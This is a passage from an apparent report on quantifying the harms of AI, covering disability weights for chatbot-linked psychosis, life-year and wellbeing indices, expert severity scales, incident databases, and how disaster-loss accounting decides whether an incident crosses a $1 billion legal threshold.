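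Hospital records also don't show whether chatbots set off psychosis or people in its early stages spend a lot of time talking to chatbots. Dolan (2026) reported in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* that 61% of the patients with "AI psychosis" at one large medical centre were having their first episode, which fits either explanation. In a four-week trial in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned about 1,000 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation. The trial can't be used to estimate R because it measured loneliness and dependence instead of psychosis and had no group without a chatbot.

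| Input | Low assumption | High assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People ill at any time | 280,000 | 560,000 | OpenAI's estimate; the low case assumes that half are false alarms |
| Disability weight | 0.492 | 0.778 | GBD surveys; the choice of state is a judgement |
| Share caused by the chatbot | 0.5% | 10% | Guess |
| YLD a year | about 700 | about 44,000 | Product of the three |

The high total is 63 times the low one. The number of cases contributes a factor of 2, the disability weight a factor of 1.6 and the share of cases caused by chatbots a factor of 20. A good study comparing similar people with and without chatbots could therefore narrow the range much more than better surveys of disability weights would. Such a study should also look for people whom a chatbot persuaded to get help, since the DALYs avoided through their shorter illnesses should be subtracted from the total.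 Suicides are counted separately, as years of life lost. The ten suicides in the previous section's example add slightly more DALYs than the low total for psychosis.

Milder harm is even harder to weight. The chatbot in the first section took four days of healthy life a year from each of 2 million users. That equals four weeks of mild depression, or a weight of 0.011 for the whole year, which is the 2013 weight for a missing thumb. But most of those users were only a little more anxious or depressed, and the GBD list has no weight for low mood short of a disorder. An assessor who follows the list strictly gives them a weight of 0, and the chatbot drops from first place to last. To keep it first, someone has to decide that a year of slightly lower mood is about as bad as a year without a thumb, and nobody has yet surveyed people on that comparison.

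## Weighting AI harms that are not ill health

A person who loses their savings to a scammer with a cloned voice may still be in perfect health. The GBD list has no weight for lost savings, so an assessor who counts only DALYs scores the fraud at zero. A leaked medical file, a biased loan refusal, a lost job and a rigged election also score zero unless they make someone ill. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes growing pressure on AI safety to cover more than physical harm, but a wider definition of safety doesn't give assessors a unit for measuring the added harms.

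The GBD researchers derive their weights by asking survey respondents which of two imaginary people is healthier. A fraud victim is no less healthy than anyone else, so researchers would have to ask something like "Which of these two people is worse off?" The answers would measure lost welfare, which the GBD researchers insist their weights do not measure. Researchers could not add the new weights to the old ones until respondents had rated the illnesses again under the new question.

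### Four conditions for a weight

Even with a new question, the method works only for harms that meet four conditions.

1. One person can be in the state, so that respondents can picture someone living in it.
2. The state has a duration, because the calculation multiplies the weight by years.
3. Respondents can compare it with death, at least indirectly.
4. The harm adds up across people, so that 1,000 cases are about 1,000 times as bad as one.

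| Harm | State of one person | Duration | Comparable with death | Adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost work | Yes | Time without a job | Yes, for long spells | Mostly | Passes |
| Fraud | Yes | Until the victim recovers | Only for large losses | Mostly | Passes for large losses |
| Loss of privacy | Only if it changes the victim's life | Often no clear end | Only in severe cases | Not for mass surveillance | Passes in part |
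| Discrimination | Its consequences only | Depends on what the victim lost | For severe consequences | No | Passes for consequences only |
| Damage to elections | No | Unclear | No | No | Fails |

Lost work is the best candidate for weighting among AI harms that are not ill health. Most people can imagine being unemployed, and statistics offices already record how long unemployment lasts. Adding up individual losses becomes less reliable when a town loses its main employer, because shops close and neighbours can no longer help each other.

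For fraud, the description should give the loss in months of income, because losing $5,000 would ruin some people but only inconvenience others. Small thefts fail the third condition because hardly anyone can say how many $20 thefts are as bad as one death. A respondent who gives a number is probably making it up.

Privacy harms differ in how well a weight can capture them. Respondents can easily picture the state of a woman whose violent former husband has found her new address through a chatbot. If a man's address sits in a leaked file that nobody opens, he lives as he did before. Surveillance of a whole population may also stop people from protesting, and that loss does not appear in any one person's weight.

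Discrimination is hard to weight because the wrong lies in how a person is treated compared with others. Two applicants who fail to get the same loan are equally short of money, even if the bank's model turned one of them down because of her race. A weight can account for the missing loan but not the unfairness. The total is also the same whether 1,000 mistaken refusals fall at random or all on one ethnic group.

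Damage to an election is not a condition that individual voters have, and some voters will be delighted with the result. Surveying each voter's feelings would mostly measure disappointment. The effect of a thousand suppressed votes can also range from nothing to the fall of a government, depending on the district. An assessor would do better to report this harm directly, for instance as the number of votes prevented compared with the winning margin.

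### Units that already go beyond disease

The economist Ilan Noy devised an index that expresses all the damage from a natural disaster in life-years, including damage to property. Its premise, according to VoxEU, is that a human life is worth the same everywhere while a dollar is not, because losing a dollar does more harm in Somalia than in Luxembourg. The formula is

life-years = M(92 − A) + 0.054 × 3 × N + 0.25 × Y/P.

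M is the number of deaths, A is the age at death and 92 is a standard life expectancy. N is the number of people the disaster injured or otherwise affected. Y is the financial damage and P is income per head, so Y/P is the damage measured in years of average income. Noy counts only a quarter of this because people spend most of their time on things other than paid work.

The 0.054 is an old World Health Organization disability weight for anxiety about a diagnosis, and Noy assumes that recovery takes three years. Each affected person therefore counts as 0.162 life-years, or 59 days, whether the flood ruined a carpet or swept away the house. This term greatly affects the total. For 1980–2012, Noy's total was 1,367 million life-years, or almost 42 million a year. *Fifty Years of Peril* (Wilson and Noy, 2022) compared disasters with terrorism from 1970 to 2019 and found losses of 19 million life-years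 from terrorism and 456 million from natural hazards, or only about 9 million a year for natural hazards. Most of the gap between the two natural-hazard estimates probably arises because the 2022 paper counted only the injured, since its terrorism data did not cover other affected people.

An assessor who applied the index to AI would face the same choice. If every customer in a data breach counted as affected, a breach covering 100 million people would equal 16 million lost life-years, the same as 400,000 deaths at 40 lost years each.

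Dividing damage by income makes rich and poor countries easier to compare. Noy (2015), in *Comparing the direct human impact of natural disasters for two cases*, found that disasters in 2011 cost New Zealand 180,000 life-years and Thailand 2,644,000, about 15 days per resident in each country. But the method can also give similar scores to very different events. Wilson and Noy report that a 2001 attack on Sri Lanka's main airport, which killed 21 people and destroyed five planes, scored about the same as the 2014 Camp Speicher massacre in Iraq, which killed at least 1,570. Income per head in Sri Lanka was then about $850, so $350 million of damage would come to roughly 100,000 life-years.

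The same arithmetic can reverse a ranking of AI risks, depending on the victims' income. The $5 billion cyberattack from the first section has a one-in-ten chance of happening each year. By Noy's formula, the average loss is about 1,600 life-years a year in a country with an income of $80,000 per head, and 50,000 in a country with $2,500. The cyberattack therefore ranks below the chatbot, at 22,000 life-years, in the richer country and above it in the poorer one.

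The factor of 0.25 has little evidence behind it. Doan and Noy (2021), in *A Comprehensive Measure of Lifeyears Lost due to COVID‐19 in 2020*, call it ad hoc and accept that no evidence could settle it. They found that the pandemic caused an average loss of 0.0237 life-years per person through economic damage and 0.0066 through deaths. The factor would have to fall from 0.25 to about 0.07 before losses from deaths exceeded economic losses, so their finding that economic losses were larger is fairly robust, though a closer comparison might not be.

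Criminologists have built a harm unit from prison sentences. Lawrence Sherman, Peter Neyroud and Eleanor Neyroud published the Cambridge Crime Harm Index in 2016. It multiplies the number of crimes of each type by the days in prison that English sentencing guidelines set as the starting point for a first offender:

harm = Σ nᵢdᵢ.

The index counts a murder as 5,475 days, a rape as 1,825 and a robbery as 365. When Weinborn, Ariel and colleagues applied it to parts of Britain in 2017, they found that about 3% of street segments had half of all recorded crime, while about 1% had half of the harm.

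The index already includes fraud, and its weights have some public authority because courts use the guidelines. However, a sentence depends on the offender's intent as well as the victim's loss. If an AI agent empties a bank account by mistake, there may be no crime, although a criminal who does it with a deepfake can go to prison. Making workers redundant is generally legal, so lost work would have no weight. Prison days also convert badly into life-years. If a murder victim loses 45 years of life, each prison day stands for three days of life, and a robbery would be as bad as losing three years, which few robbery victims would accept.

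Wellbeing-years are a better fit for lost work. One wellbeing-year, or WELLBY, is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year:

WELLBYs = people × change in life satisfaction × years.

In 2021 the British Treasury recommended valuing a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. For the lower figure, it treated a year in good health as worth seven WELLBYs, assuming that a healthy person rates their life satisfaction at 8 and that a state as bad as death rates 1. Andrew Clark and colleagues found in *The Origins of Happiness* (2018) that unemployed people in Britain were about 0.7 points less satisfied than similar people with jobs. By these figures, a year of unemployment is as bad as losing a tenth of a healthy year. If AI put a million people out of work for a year, the loss would be 700,000 WELLBYs, or 100,000 healthy years.

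That estimate attributes the whole difference in satisfaction to unemployment, although unhappy people may also be more likely to lose their jobs. Small harms spread across many people are also hard to detect. Suppose political deepfakes lowered everyone's satisfaction by 0.01 points. In a country of 50 million, that would be a loss of 500,000 WELLBYs a year, but researchers would need about 300,000 respondents both before and after to detect it. The effect of unemployment is much easier to measure because it is large for each person affected.

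### The severity scales in AI research

AI researchers mostly rate harms on ordered scales instead of measuring them in units. Many of these scales start from the framework in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The framework separates tangible harms, such as injuries and financial losses, from intangible ones, such as bias and privacy violations, because observers agree more readily on whether a tangible harm has happened. It has no severity levels, which Hoffmann and Frase left for later versions.

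The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to read reports of each incident and rate its severity from negligible to catastrophic in 13 categories, including psychological harm and "epistemic harm" (damage to what people know or believe). According to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents. Because it rates incidents one at a time, it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

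The most ambitious use of such a scale is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts rated 24 AI risks on a scale with anchors in ten areas of harm. The anchors for four of those areas appear here in shortened form.

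| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data | At most slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
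| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state | Global democratic collapse |

Some harms in the same row are oddly matched. A breach that exposes two million people's data is at the same level as an accident that kills 500,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors at one level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. The money column also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for a catastrophe after a pilot test, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but left the level below unchanged.

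### From an ordered scale to a weight

An ordered scale shows that level 4 is worse than level 3 but not how much worse. Turning it into a unit of harm takes the same work as a disability-weight study. Someone has to decide how many level-3 incidents are as bad as one level-4 incident, then do the same for every other step. They also have to compare harms across columns, for example by deciding how large a privacy breach must be to be as bad as ten deaths. Finally, they have to tie the scale to a quantity that has meaning outside it, such as life-years.

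Averaging the level numbers skips all three decisions. It treats the steps between levels as equal, which is false for the physical-harm column, where level 4 alone runs from mass casualties to a million deaths. If one risk is certain to reach level 3, and another has a 60% chance of level 1 and a 40% chance of level 5, their averages are 3 and 2.6, so the first looks worse. But if the harm is physical, the first causes at most 99 casualties, while the second has an expected toll of at least 400,000 deaths. Replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 would keep the order of the levels but reverse the ranking of the risks.

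In the Delphi results, the experts spread 100 points across the five levels for each risk, and Saeri and colleagues report the mean level. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers both average 3.49, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe over five years and the second 16.6%. The full spread is therefore more useful than the mean, but it doesn't show what kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues note that some may have concentrated on one area of harm, such as money, and given too little weight to others. Because the scale stops at level 5, a risk certain to both kill two million people and bankrupt a continent would score the same as a risk certain to do only one of these.

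Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, present an index that they say needs only an order. They used 816 expert annotations of AI incidents and ranked nine groups of victims from artists (1) to the general public (9). For each type of harm, the index is the area under a curve of ranks, which works out as

AIH = (average rank − 0.5)/9.

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and physical harm scored 0.73. Physical harm scored lower because its victims were more often users and vulnerable people, whom the researchers had ranked below governments and the general public. The scores don't measure how badly anyone was hurt, so a death and a bruise count the same if they happen to the same group.

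The researchers call their rank numbers arbitrary and invite others to change the order. When they swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, the ranking of harms hardly changed. With the most favourable order, however, the score for political harm fell to 0.13. Averaging the ranks also assumes that the nine groups are evenly spaced, although the researchers describe the method as free of numerical assumptions. The index summarises whom a type of harm tends to reach, and using it as a weight would be a mistake.

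### What incident databases can supply

A weight is only useful with a number of cases to multiply it by. Incident databases can supply that number, but they contain mainly the cases that journalists notice. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used health agencies' methods for tracking epidemics from incomplete reports. They checked the methods on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing such cars to report every collision.

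The researchers sorted each month into phases, such as "rapid expansion", first using the AI Incident Database and then using California's reports. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was

κ = (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

Part of this failure was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California had at least one collision in every month. (The paper counts 85 months, although its dates span only 74.) The test also covered only the timing of incidents, not their severity. It is still strong evidence against using database counts as numbers of cases, especially since self-driving cars probably get more press attention than most AI systems.

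Incident counts also need a denominator that measures use. The number of self-driving incidents in the database was roughly flat while the distance driven grew, so incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though the trend was not statistically significant. Nobody records a comparable measure for deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

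An assessor should therefore look for case numbers first in crime surveys, labour statistics and compulsory breach notifications. Incident databases are more useful for writing the descriptions that survey respondents read. Reading reports of the 296 deepfake incidents that Abraham and colleagues found would show which consequences victims mention repeatedly. That could prevent an omission like the one that once led to a weight of 0.033 for deafness.

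### A feasible weighting study

A first study could cover 40 states, of which 25 are illnesses and injuries from the GBD list and 15 are new. One description might read: "This person lost six months' income to a caller who imitated their daughter's voice. The bank refunded nothing. They worry about bills and have stopped answering the phone." Others could describe someone eight months after losing an office job, or someone whose colleagues have all seen fake sexual images of them. The study would exclude elections and mass surveillance because they fail the first or the fourth condition.

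Each respondent would see 15 random pairs and choose the person who is worse off in each. Forty states make 780 pairs, so 6,000 respondents would give about 115 answers per pair. The researchers should draw a random sample of 1,500 people in each of four countries with different incomes and welfare systems, since losing a job is worse where there is no unemployment benefit. They should also recruit a separate group of fraud victims and unemployed people to see whether experience changes the answers.

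Linking the weights to death is the hardest part. Respondents could say how much of their life they would give up to avoid a year in each state. An answer of one month implies a weight of 1/12, or 0.083. A second group could compare programmes that prevent deaths with programmes that prevent cases of the harm. If each death loses 40 years of life, a weight of 0.083 means preventing 1,000 deaths is worth as much as preventing 480,000 year-long cases. People handle such large numbers badly, so researchers should vary them and check whether the answers change.

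They should also publish in advance which results would count as failure. If raising the number of cases tenfold barely changed people's choices, or if the two methods gave weights ten times apart for most of the new states, the study would have ranked the harms without measuring how severe each one is, and the weights should not go into a DALY total. Large changes after small edits to a description would be nearly as damaging. The criteria should also limit refusals, because if a third of respondents would not trade any number of frauds against a death, leaving them out would produce a weight that represents only the people willing to make the trade.

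## Deciding which money losses to count

Money can measure some harms that have no disability weight, such as fraud, lost work, burnt houses and idle factories. But estimates of the cost of the January 2025 Los Angeles fires range from $28 billion to $275 billion. Much of that gap comes from what each estimator chose to count. The same choices determine whether an AI incident passes a $1 billion threshold.

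### From an event to a total

An assessor can build a money total in six steps.

1. Fix the event, the area and the period.
2. List the direct losses, meaning the value of the property that the event destroyed or damaged.
3. Add the indirect losses, meaning the income and output that people lost because of the damage.
4. Remove anything that appears twice.
5. Separate transfers, which move wealth from one person to another, from destruction, which leaves everyone together with less.
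6. Split the total into the part that insurers pay and the part that they don't.

Double counting is the easiest mistake to make. Bockarjova, Rietveld and Verhoef (2007), in *Survey paper on economic costs of extreme events*, explain that an asset's value equals the discounted income it will earn. A machine that will earn $1.3 million a year for ten years is worth about $10 million at a discount rate of 5%. If a flood destroys it, an assessor can count its price or its lost income, but adding them gives a false total of about $20 million. If the factory's undamaged equipment and staff stand idle until a new machine arrives, the income they would have produced is a separate loss.

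Spending and income can overlap in the same way. If a restaurant closes and loses $100,000 in sales, the wages, rent and profits of the restaurant and its suppliers fall by the same $100,000 in total. An assessor can count the lost spending or the lost income, but not both.

The area matters because losses in one place are partly gains in another. Suppose the flooded factory has a supplier and a competitor in other towns, and the government gives the factory a $1 million grant.

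| Item, in millions of dollars | Flooded town | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Machine destroyed | 10 | 10 |
| Income lost while the rest of the factory was idle | 3 | 3 |
| Income lost by the supplier | not counted | 2 |
| Extra income of the competitor | not counted | −1 |
| Income the machine would have earned | already in its price | already in its price |
| Government grant | transfer | transfer |
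| Total | 13 | 14 |

The grant moves part of the cost from the factory to taxpayers without changing the total. If insurers pay $8 million, they cover 62% of the town's loss or 57% of the country's.

Bockarjova and colleagues describe two common definitions of "direct" loss. Some economists count every loss inside the disaster area as direct, including lost income. Others count only physical damage as direct and all lost income as indirect, as the six steps do. The factory's $3 million of lost income is therefore direct under the first definition and indirect under the second, so readers need to check the list of items rather than rely on the label.

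### What the main sources include

The UN and the World Bank use damage and loss assessment, which a UN commission in Latin America developed in the 1970s. Assessors record damage and losses separately. Damage is the cost of repairing or replacing physical assets, and losses are the income people forgo and the extra costs they bear until the economy recovers. For Thailand's 2011 floods, the World Bank put damage at about $21 billion and losses at about $26 billion, so counting only damage would have left out more than half the total.

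Such an assessment takes weeks of fieldwork, and nobody does one for every disaster. For yearly totals, most people rely on a few databases. The reinsurers Swiss Re and Munich Re, which insure other insurers, each have one. The University of Louvain in Belgium has EM-DAT, the Emergency Events Database. The nonprofit Climate Central keeps a list of US weather disasters that cost at least $1 billion.

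| Source | Counts | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| UN and World Bank assessments | Damage, and lost income until recovery | A money value for deaths |
| Swiss Re | Property damage and the business interruption it directly causes | Suppliers' lost earnings, shortfalls in GDP, reputation, quality of life |
| Munich Re | Insured and uninsured losses | Heat waves and droughts, in its 2025 figures |
| EM-DAT | Total damage, often copied from reinsurers | Many disasters in countries with little insurance |
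| Climate Central | Property, crops, business interruption, firefighting | Health costs, the value of lives lost, supply chains, damage to nature |

These differences show in the totals for natural disasters in 2025. Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026) gives $220 billion and Munich Re's *Climate change presses on* (2026) gives $224 billion, while EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026) gives $169.7 billion. EM-DAT's total is the lowest even though it includes droughts, probably because many of its entries have no money figure. EM-DAT's *Economic Impact Variables* says that figures tend to exist only for major disasters in countries with insurance.

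One inconsistent entry can also change a ranking. In EM-DAT, November's floods in southern Thailand rank second among the year's costliest disasters, at $15.6 billion, but that provisional figure includes indirect effects on GDP. Munich Re ranks the Myanmar earthquake second, at about $12 billion. Swiss Re Institute warns that methods for estimating economic losses differ so much that the figures are "not directly comparable" and indicate only an order of magnitude.

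The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and climate agency, kept the American list for decades but stopped in May 2025. Adam Smith, the list's lead scientist, had left the agency in April after pressure to stop working on it, according to Carrier Management (2025). Climate Central hired Smith and relaunched the list on October 22 with the same method (Climate Central, 2025), so researchers can still compare new disasters with old ones. However, a law that relied on a single database could suddenly lose its measure if that database were discontinued.

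The method has held up fairly well. A 2012 review found that it underestimated average losses by about 10% to 15%, and NOAA corrected the figures. For 2023, NOAA's estimates were below the insurance industry's for 12 of 28 disasters and within the industry's range for the other 16. The list held 453 disasters in September 2026, according to Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters*. That number can rise without a new disaster, because adjusting for inflation can move an old one above the $1 billion threshold.

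### Published totals for the Los Angeles fires

The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 killed about 30 people directly and destroyed more than 16,000 buildings. Within weeks, economists at the county's development corporation estimated the damage in *Impact of 2025 Los Angeles Wildfires and Comparative Study* (Horton, Sedgwick and colleagues, 2025), which separated property damage from lost output. Two economists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) published a higher total at about the same time (Insurance Journal, 2025). The weather company AccuWeather had issued the highest estimate while the fires were still burning.

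| Source | Total, in billions of dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Horton and colleagues | 28.0 to 53.8 | Property damage only |
| Munich Re | 53 | Insured and uninsured losses |
| EM-DAT | 53 | Total damage |
| Climate Central's *2025 in review* (2026) | 61.2 | Property, business interruption, firefighting and other direct costs |
| UCLA economists, in Insurance Journal | 95 to 164 | Economic losses |
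| AccuWeather | 250 to 275 | Damage, lost business, future health effects and more |

The two $53 billion figures probably aren't independent, since EM-DAT often takes its totals from reinsurers. Horton and colleagues also count lost output in the county over five years, which they estimate at between $4.6 billion and $8.9 billion. Together with property damage, the total is $32.6 billion to $62.7 billion, a range that includes the figures from Munich Re, EM-DAT and Climate Central.

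The estimate of lost output shows how much the first of the six steps matters. Widening the area from one county to seven raises the estimate to between $5.0 billion and $9.7 billion. The estimate covers losses only through 2029, although in the slowest scenario businesses would not fully recover until 2034. A later version of the study, in Los Angeles County's *Analysis from DEO and LAEDC spotlights the economic toll* (2025), raised the estimate to between $5.2 billion and $10.1 billion. Horton and colleagues also list $1.9 billion to $3.7 billion of lost wages and other labour income, and up to $1.4 billion of lost taxes. Adding these to lost output would count them twice, because businesses pay wages and taxes out of what they sell.

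The UCLA total is harder to reconcile with the others. It was based on an assumed $75 billion of insured losses, but a year later Swiss Re and Munich Re put them at about $40 billion. The lower figure for insured losses could explain up to $35 billion of the difference.

AccuWeather's estimate includes medical costs and damage to survivors' physical and mental health over the following decade, real harms that the databases omit. DePillis reports in the New York Times that AccuWeather also considered short-term falls in the value of public companies, and that it declined to give a breakdown because its method is "proprietary". A company's share price reflects the profits investors expect, so adding a fall in that price to lost profits can count the same loss twice. Without a breakdown, nobody outside AccuWeather can check whether the estimate does this, so an assessor shouldn't use it.

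The lower totals understate the full harm. Grist's *In 2025, the US suffered a billion-dollar disaster every 10 days* (2026) reports that smoke from the fires probably killed hundreds of people. At $10 million a life, 400 such deaths would add $4 billion. An assessor who reports deaths on a separate line should leave that $4 billion out of the money total, or the same deaths will be counted twice.

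### The gap between economic and insured losses

Insured losses are the most reliable figures in these databases because they rest on claims that companies have paid or expect to pay, but they leave out uninsured damage. According to Swiss Re Institute, insurers covered $107 billion of the $220 billion that natural catastrophes cost in 2025. The uninsured share, 51%, was the lowest the institute has recorded, mainly because so much of the damage was in the United States, where insurance is common. In emerging economies, 80% to 90% of losses are usually uninsured.

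An assessor who ranked disasters by insured loss would therefore give more weight to those in rich countries. In Munich Re's figures for 2025, the second-largest insured loss came from a series of thunderstorms in the central and southern United States, where insurers paid $7 billion of the $9.4 billion total loss. The earthquake in Myanmar caused more damage, about $12 billion, and killed around 4,500 people, but only a small part of the damage was insured.

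A more important omission for AI is liability claims, which Swiss Re Institute leaves out of its insured losses, along with life insurance. It acknowledges that this understates the cost of man-made disasters. If an AI system injured people or ruined businesses, many of the victims would sue the developer or the company that used the system, and the total would not include what the defendant's liability insurer paid. The institute also records only events that pass a minimum size, such as $68.1 million of insured loss for most types or 20 people dead or missing, so thousands of small AI-assisted frauds would be left out.

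### Outages and malware

All these databases mainly record property damage, but a digital disaster may leave every building and computer physically undamaged. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and wiped their data. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Property Claim Services, an insurance data firm, put insured losses at roughly $3 billion, most of it under ordinary property policies that insurers had not designed for malware.

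The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that Russia had launched the attack and that the policies excluded acts of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the parties settled in 2024. For more than six years, it was unclear whether a large part of the loss was insured.

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a firm that measures outages for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of this, or $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. That is a smaller share than for NotPetya. Cyber policies often pay for an outage only after it has lasted several hours, and many large companies had low coverage limits.

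An assessor who applied the six steps to the CrowdStrike outage would find almost no direct loss. The computers worked again once technicians deleted a file. Nearly all the harm was lost income and staff time, which disaster accountants usually treat as a consequence of damage. Some of the income was only moved or delayed, because stranded passengers bought tickets from other airlines and shoppers came back the next day. The $5.4 billion figure covers losses at particular companies, so it leaves out losses at smaller and foreign firms and any gains elsewhere.

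### Two figures for cybercrime

Estimates for cybercrime as a whole differ even more. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti estimated in 2026 that it causes about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion of losses for 2024, about a thirtieth of that estimate.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how the larger figure was calculated. The estimate followed a review of 27 earlier ones. It combines a survey of British businesses and a survey of American individuals, both scaled up to the whole world, with global spending on cybersecurity. The total includes victims' direct losses and the cost of responding to attacks and defending against them, but not stolen trade secrets or damaged reputations.

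The FBI's figure is the sum of the losses reported in 859,532 complaints, an average of about $19,300 each. It excludes losses that nobody reported, and most of the people who complained were American. If the United States suffers a quarter of the world's cybercrime losses, roughly its share of the world economy, it accounts for $125 billion of the $500 billion. That is between seven and eight times the FBI's figure, rather than thirty times. Unreported crime could explain much of the remaining gap, and so could spending on response and defence.

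Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI's figure of $16.6 billion as a lower bound and the $500 billion figure only as an order-of-magnitude guide. That seems right for victims' losses. But even $16.6 billion may overstate the wealth destroyed, because about four-fifths of it came from fraud, in which the money usually ends up with the criminal.

### Stolen money

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, November 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*). This was about four times the roughly $1.5 billion stolen from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, a theft the FBI also attributed to North Korea. The Binance thieves gained roughly what their victims lost, at least until they tried to sell it. The theft destroyed no factories or useful data. If the thieves' wealth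 is counted along with everyone else's, the total loss is close to zero, apart from the cost of the attack, the investigation and the new security.

It would be strange to record a loss of zero for one of the largest thefts in history because the thief gained what the victim lost. Britain's Home Office counts stolen property as a cost of crime because the victims never agreed to the transfer. There is also a practical reason to count it. A government that steals billions may spend them on weapons, and the robbed exchange's accounts would not include the harm those weapons cause.

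The argument against counting transfers is that it makes unlike events look alike. A fire that destroys $6.3 billion of houses leaves a country with fewer houses and years of work to replace them, while a theft of the same size destroys no houses. Reporting transfers on a separate line avoids the problems with both counting and omitting them, because readers can choose whether to include them.

An assessor can easily count a theft twice, even when thefts are listed on a separate line. If an exchange repays its customers in full, the loss moves from the customers to the exchange's owners but stays at $6.3 billion. Adding the customers' original losses to the exchange's payments would give $12.6 billion.

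### Either side of $1 billion

California and New York set their money threshold at more than $1 billion of property damage or loss from one incident. Whether an attack crosses that threshold can depend on how those words are interpreted. Suppose an AI agent acting without oversight spreads malware through thousands of companies over three weeks. The table adds up the losses from this hypothetical attack, one kind at a time.

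| Loss added | Amount, in millions of dollars | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Wiped computers and data | 400 | 400 |
| Overtime and outside investigators | 150 | 550 |
| Ransoms | 200 | 750 |
| Income lost by infected companies | 500 | 1,250 |
| Income lost by their suppliers and customers | 250 | 1,500 |
| Extra income of competitors | −600 | 900 |

The attack falls below the threshold if the assessor counts only property losses and the ransoms. It exceeds the threshold if the assessor adds the infected companies' lost income, but falls below again if the assessor also subtracts their competitors' gains. Lawyers for the developer and for the state could each defend a figure that suited their side.

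The same question has different answers for real events. None of the events in the next table met the other conditions in the two laws, but they show how the money test alone would apply.

| Event | Property damage or loss | All losses |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles fires, 2025 | Above $1 billion | Above |
| Texas Hill Country flood, 2025 | Below | Below in Climate Central's count |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Depends on the value of wiped data | Above |
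| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Probably far below | Above |
| Binance theft, 2026 | Above if stolen assets count | Above for the victims, near zero if the thieves' gains count |

The Texas flood killed more than 100 people and was one of the deadliest inland floods in American history, but it did not make the list of billion-dollar disasters. A threshold that could be met by either deaths or dollar losses would include it.

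The limit to a single incident is just as important. If a court treated the invented attack as three separate waves of equal size, each would cost about $417 million even with the infected companies' lost income, and none would meet the threshold. Reinsurers have the same problem with storms, so their contracts often contain an "hours clause" that counts, for example, all wind damage within 72 hours as one event. A law on AI could include a similar rule, but because malware can lie dormant for months, it would be better to group losses by common cause than by a fixed number of hours.

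Counting a whole year's losses instead would remove the argument about incidents but create a worse one about how much harm AI added. If cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, losses reach $1 billion about every 18 hours, so a yearly threshold would have to cover only the harm that AI added. A model that increased cybercrime by 0.2% would add $1 billion a year without any single attack coming near the threshold. But nobody could detect a 0.2% increase when the total could be anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion.

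A money threshold should therefore come with its accounting rules. One version would be "more than $1 billion of losses in the United States within 12 months of attacks or failures with a common cause, before insurance, counting repairs, response costs, stolen property and the lost income of the organisations directly affected, but not suppliers' losses, competitors' gains or share prices". The invented attack counts as $1.25 billion under that rule, which is above the threshold. The rule should also state whose estimate to use and when, because early estimates can be far too high. Developers in California have 15 days to report a serious incident, but a month after the Los Angeles fires, one estimate of insured losses was still nearly twice the figure insurers later settled on.

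## Estimating losses with a catastrophe model

An insurer that covers houses in Florida can't set its prices from its own claims alone, because decades may pass between the worst hurricanes. Insurers nevertheless used to rely on the last five to 25 years of catastrophe losses. In 1992, Hurricane Andrew cost them about $15.5 billion and bankrupted nine companies, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018). A few hours after the storm hit, a modelling company estimated the loss at $13 billion. Insurers had made little use of catastrophe models until then, but the models soon became standard.

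A catastrophe model simulates thousands of possible disasters, calculates what each would cost and counts how often losses exceed a given amount. Like the Reactor Safety Study, it calculates the risk because the record of past events is too short to estimate it from directly.

### The four parts of a model

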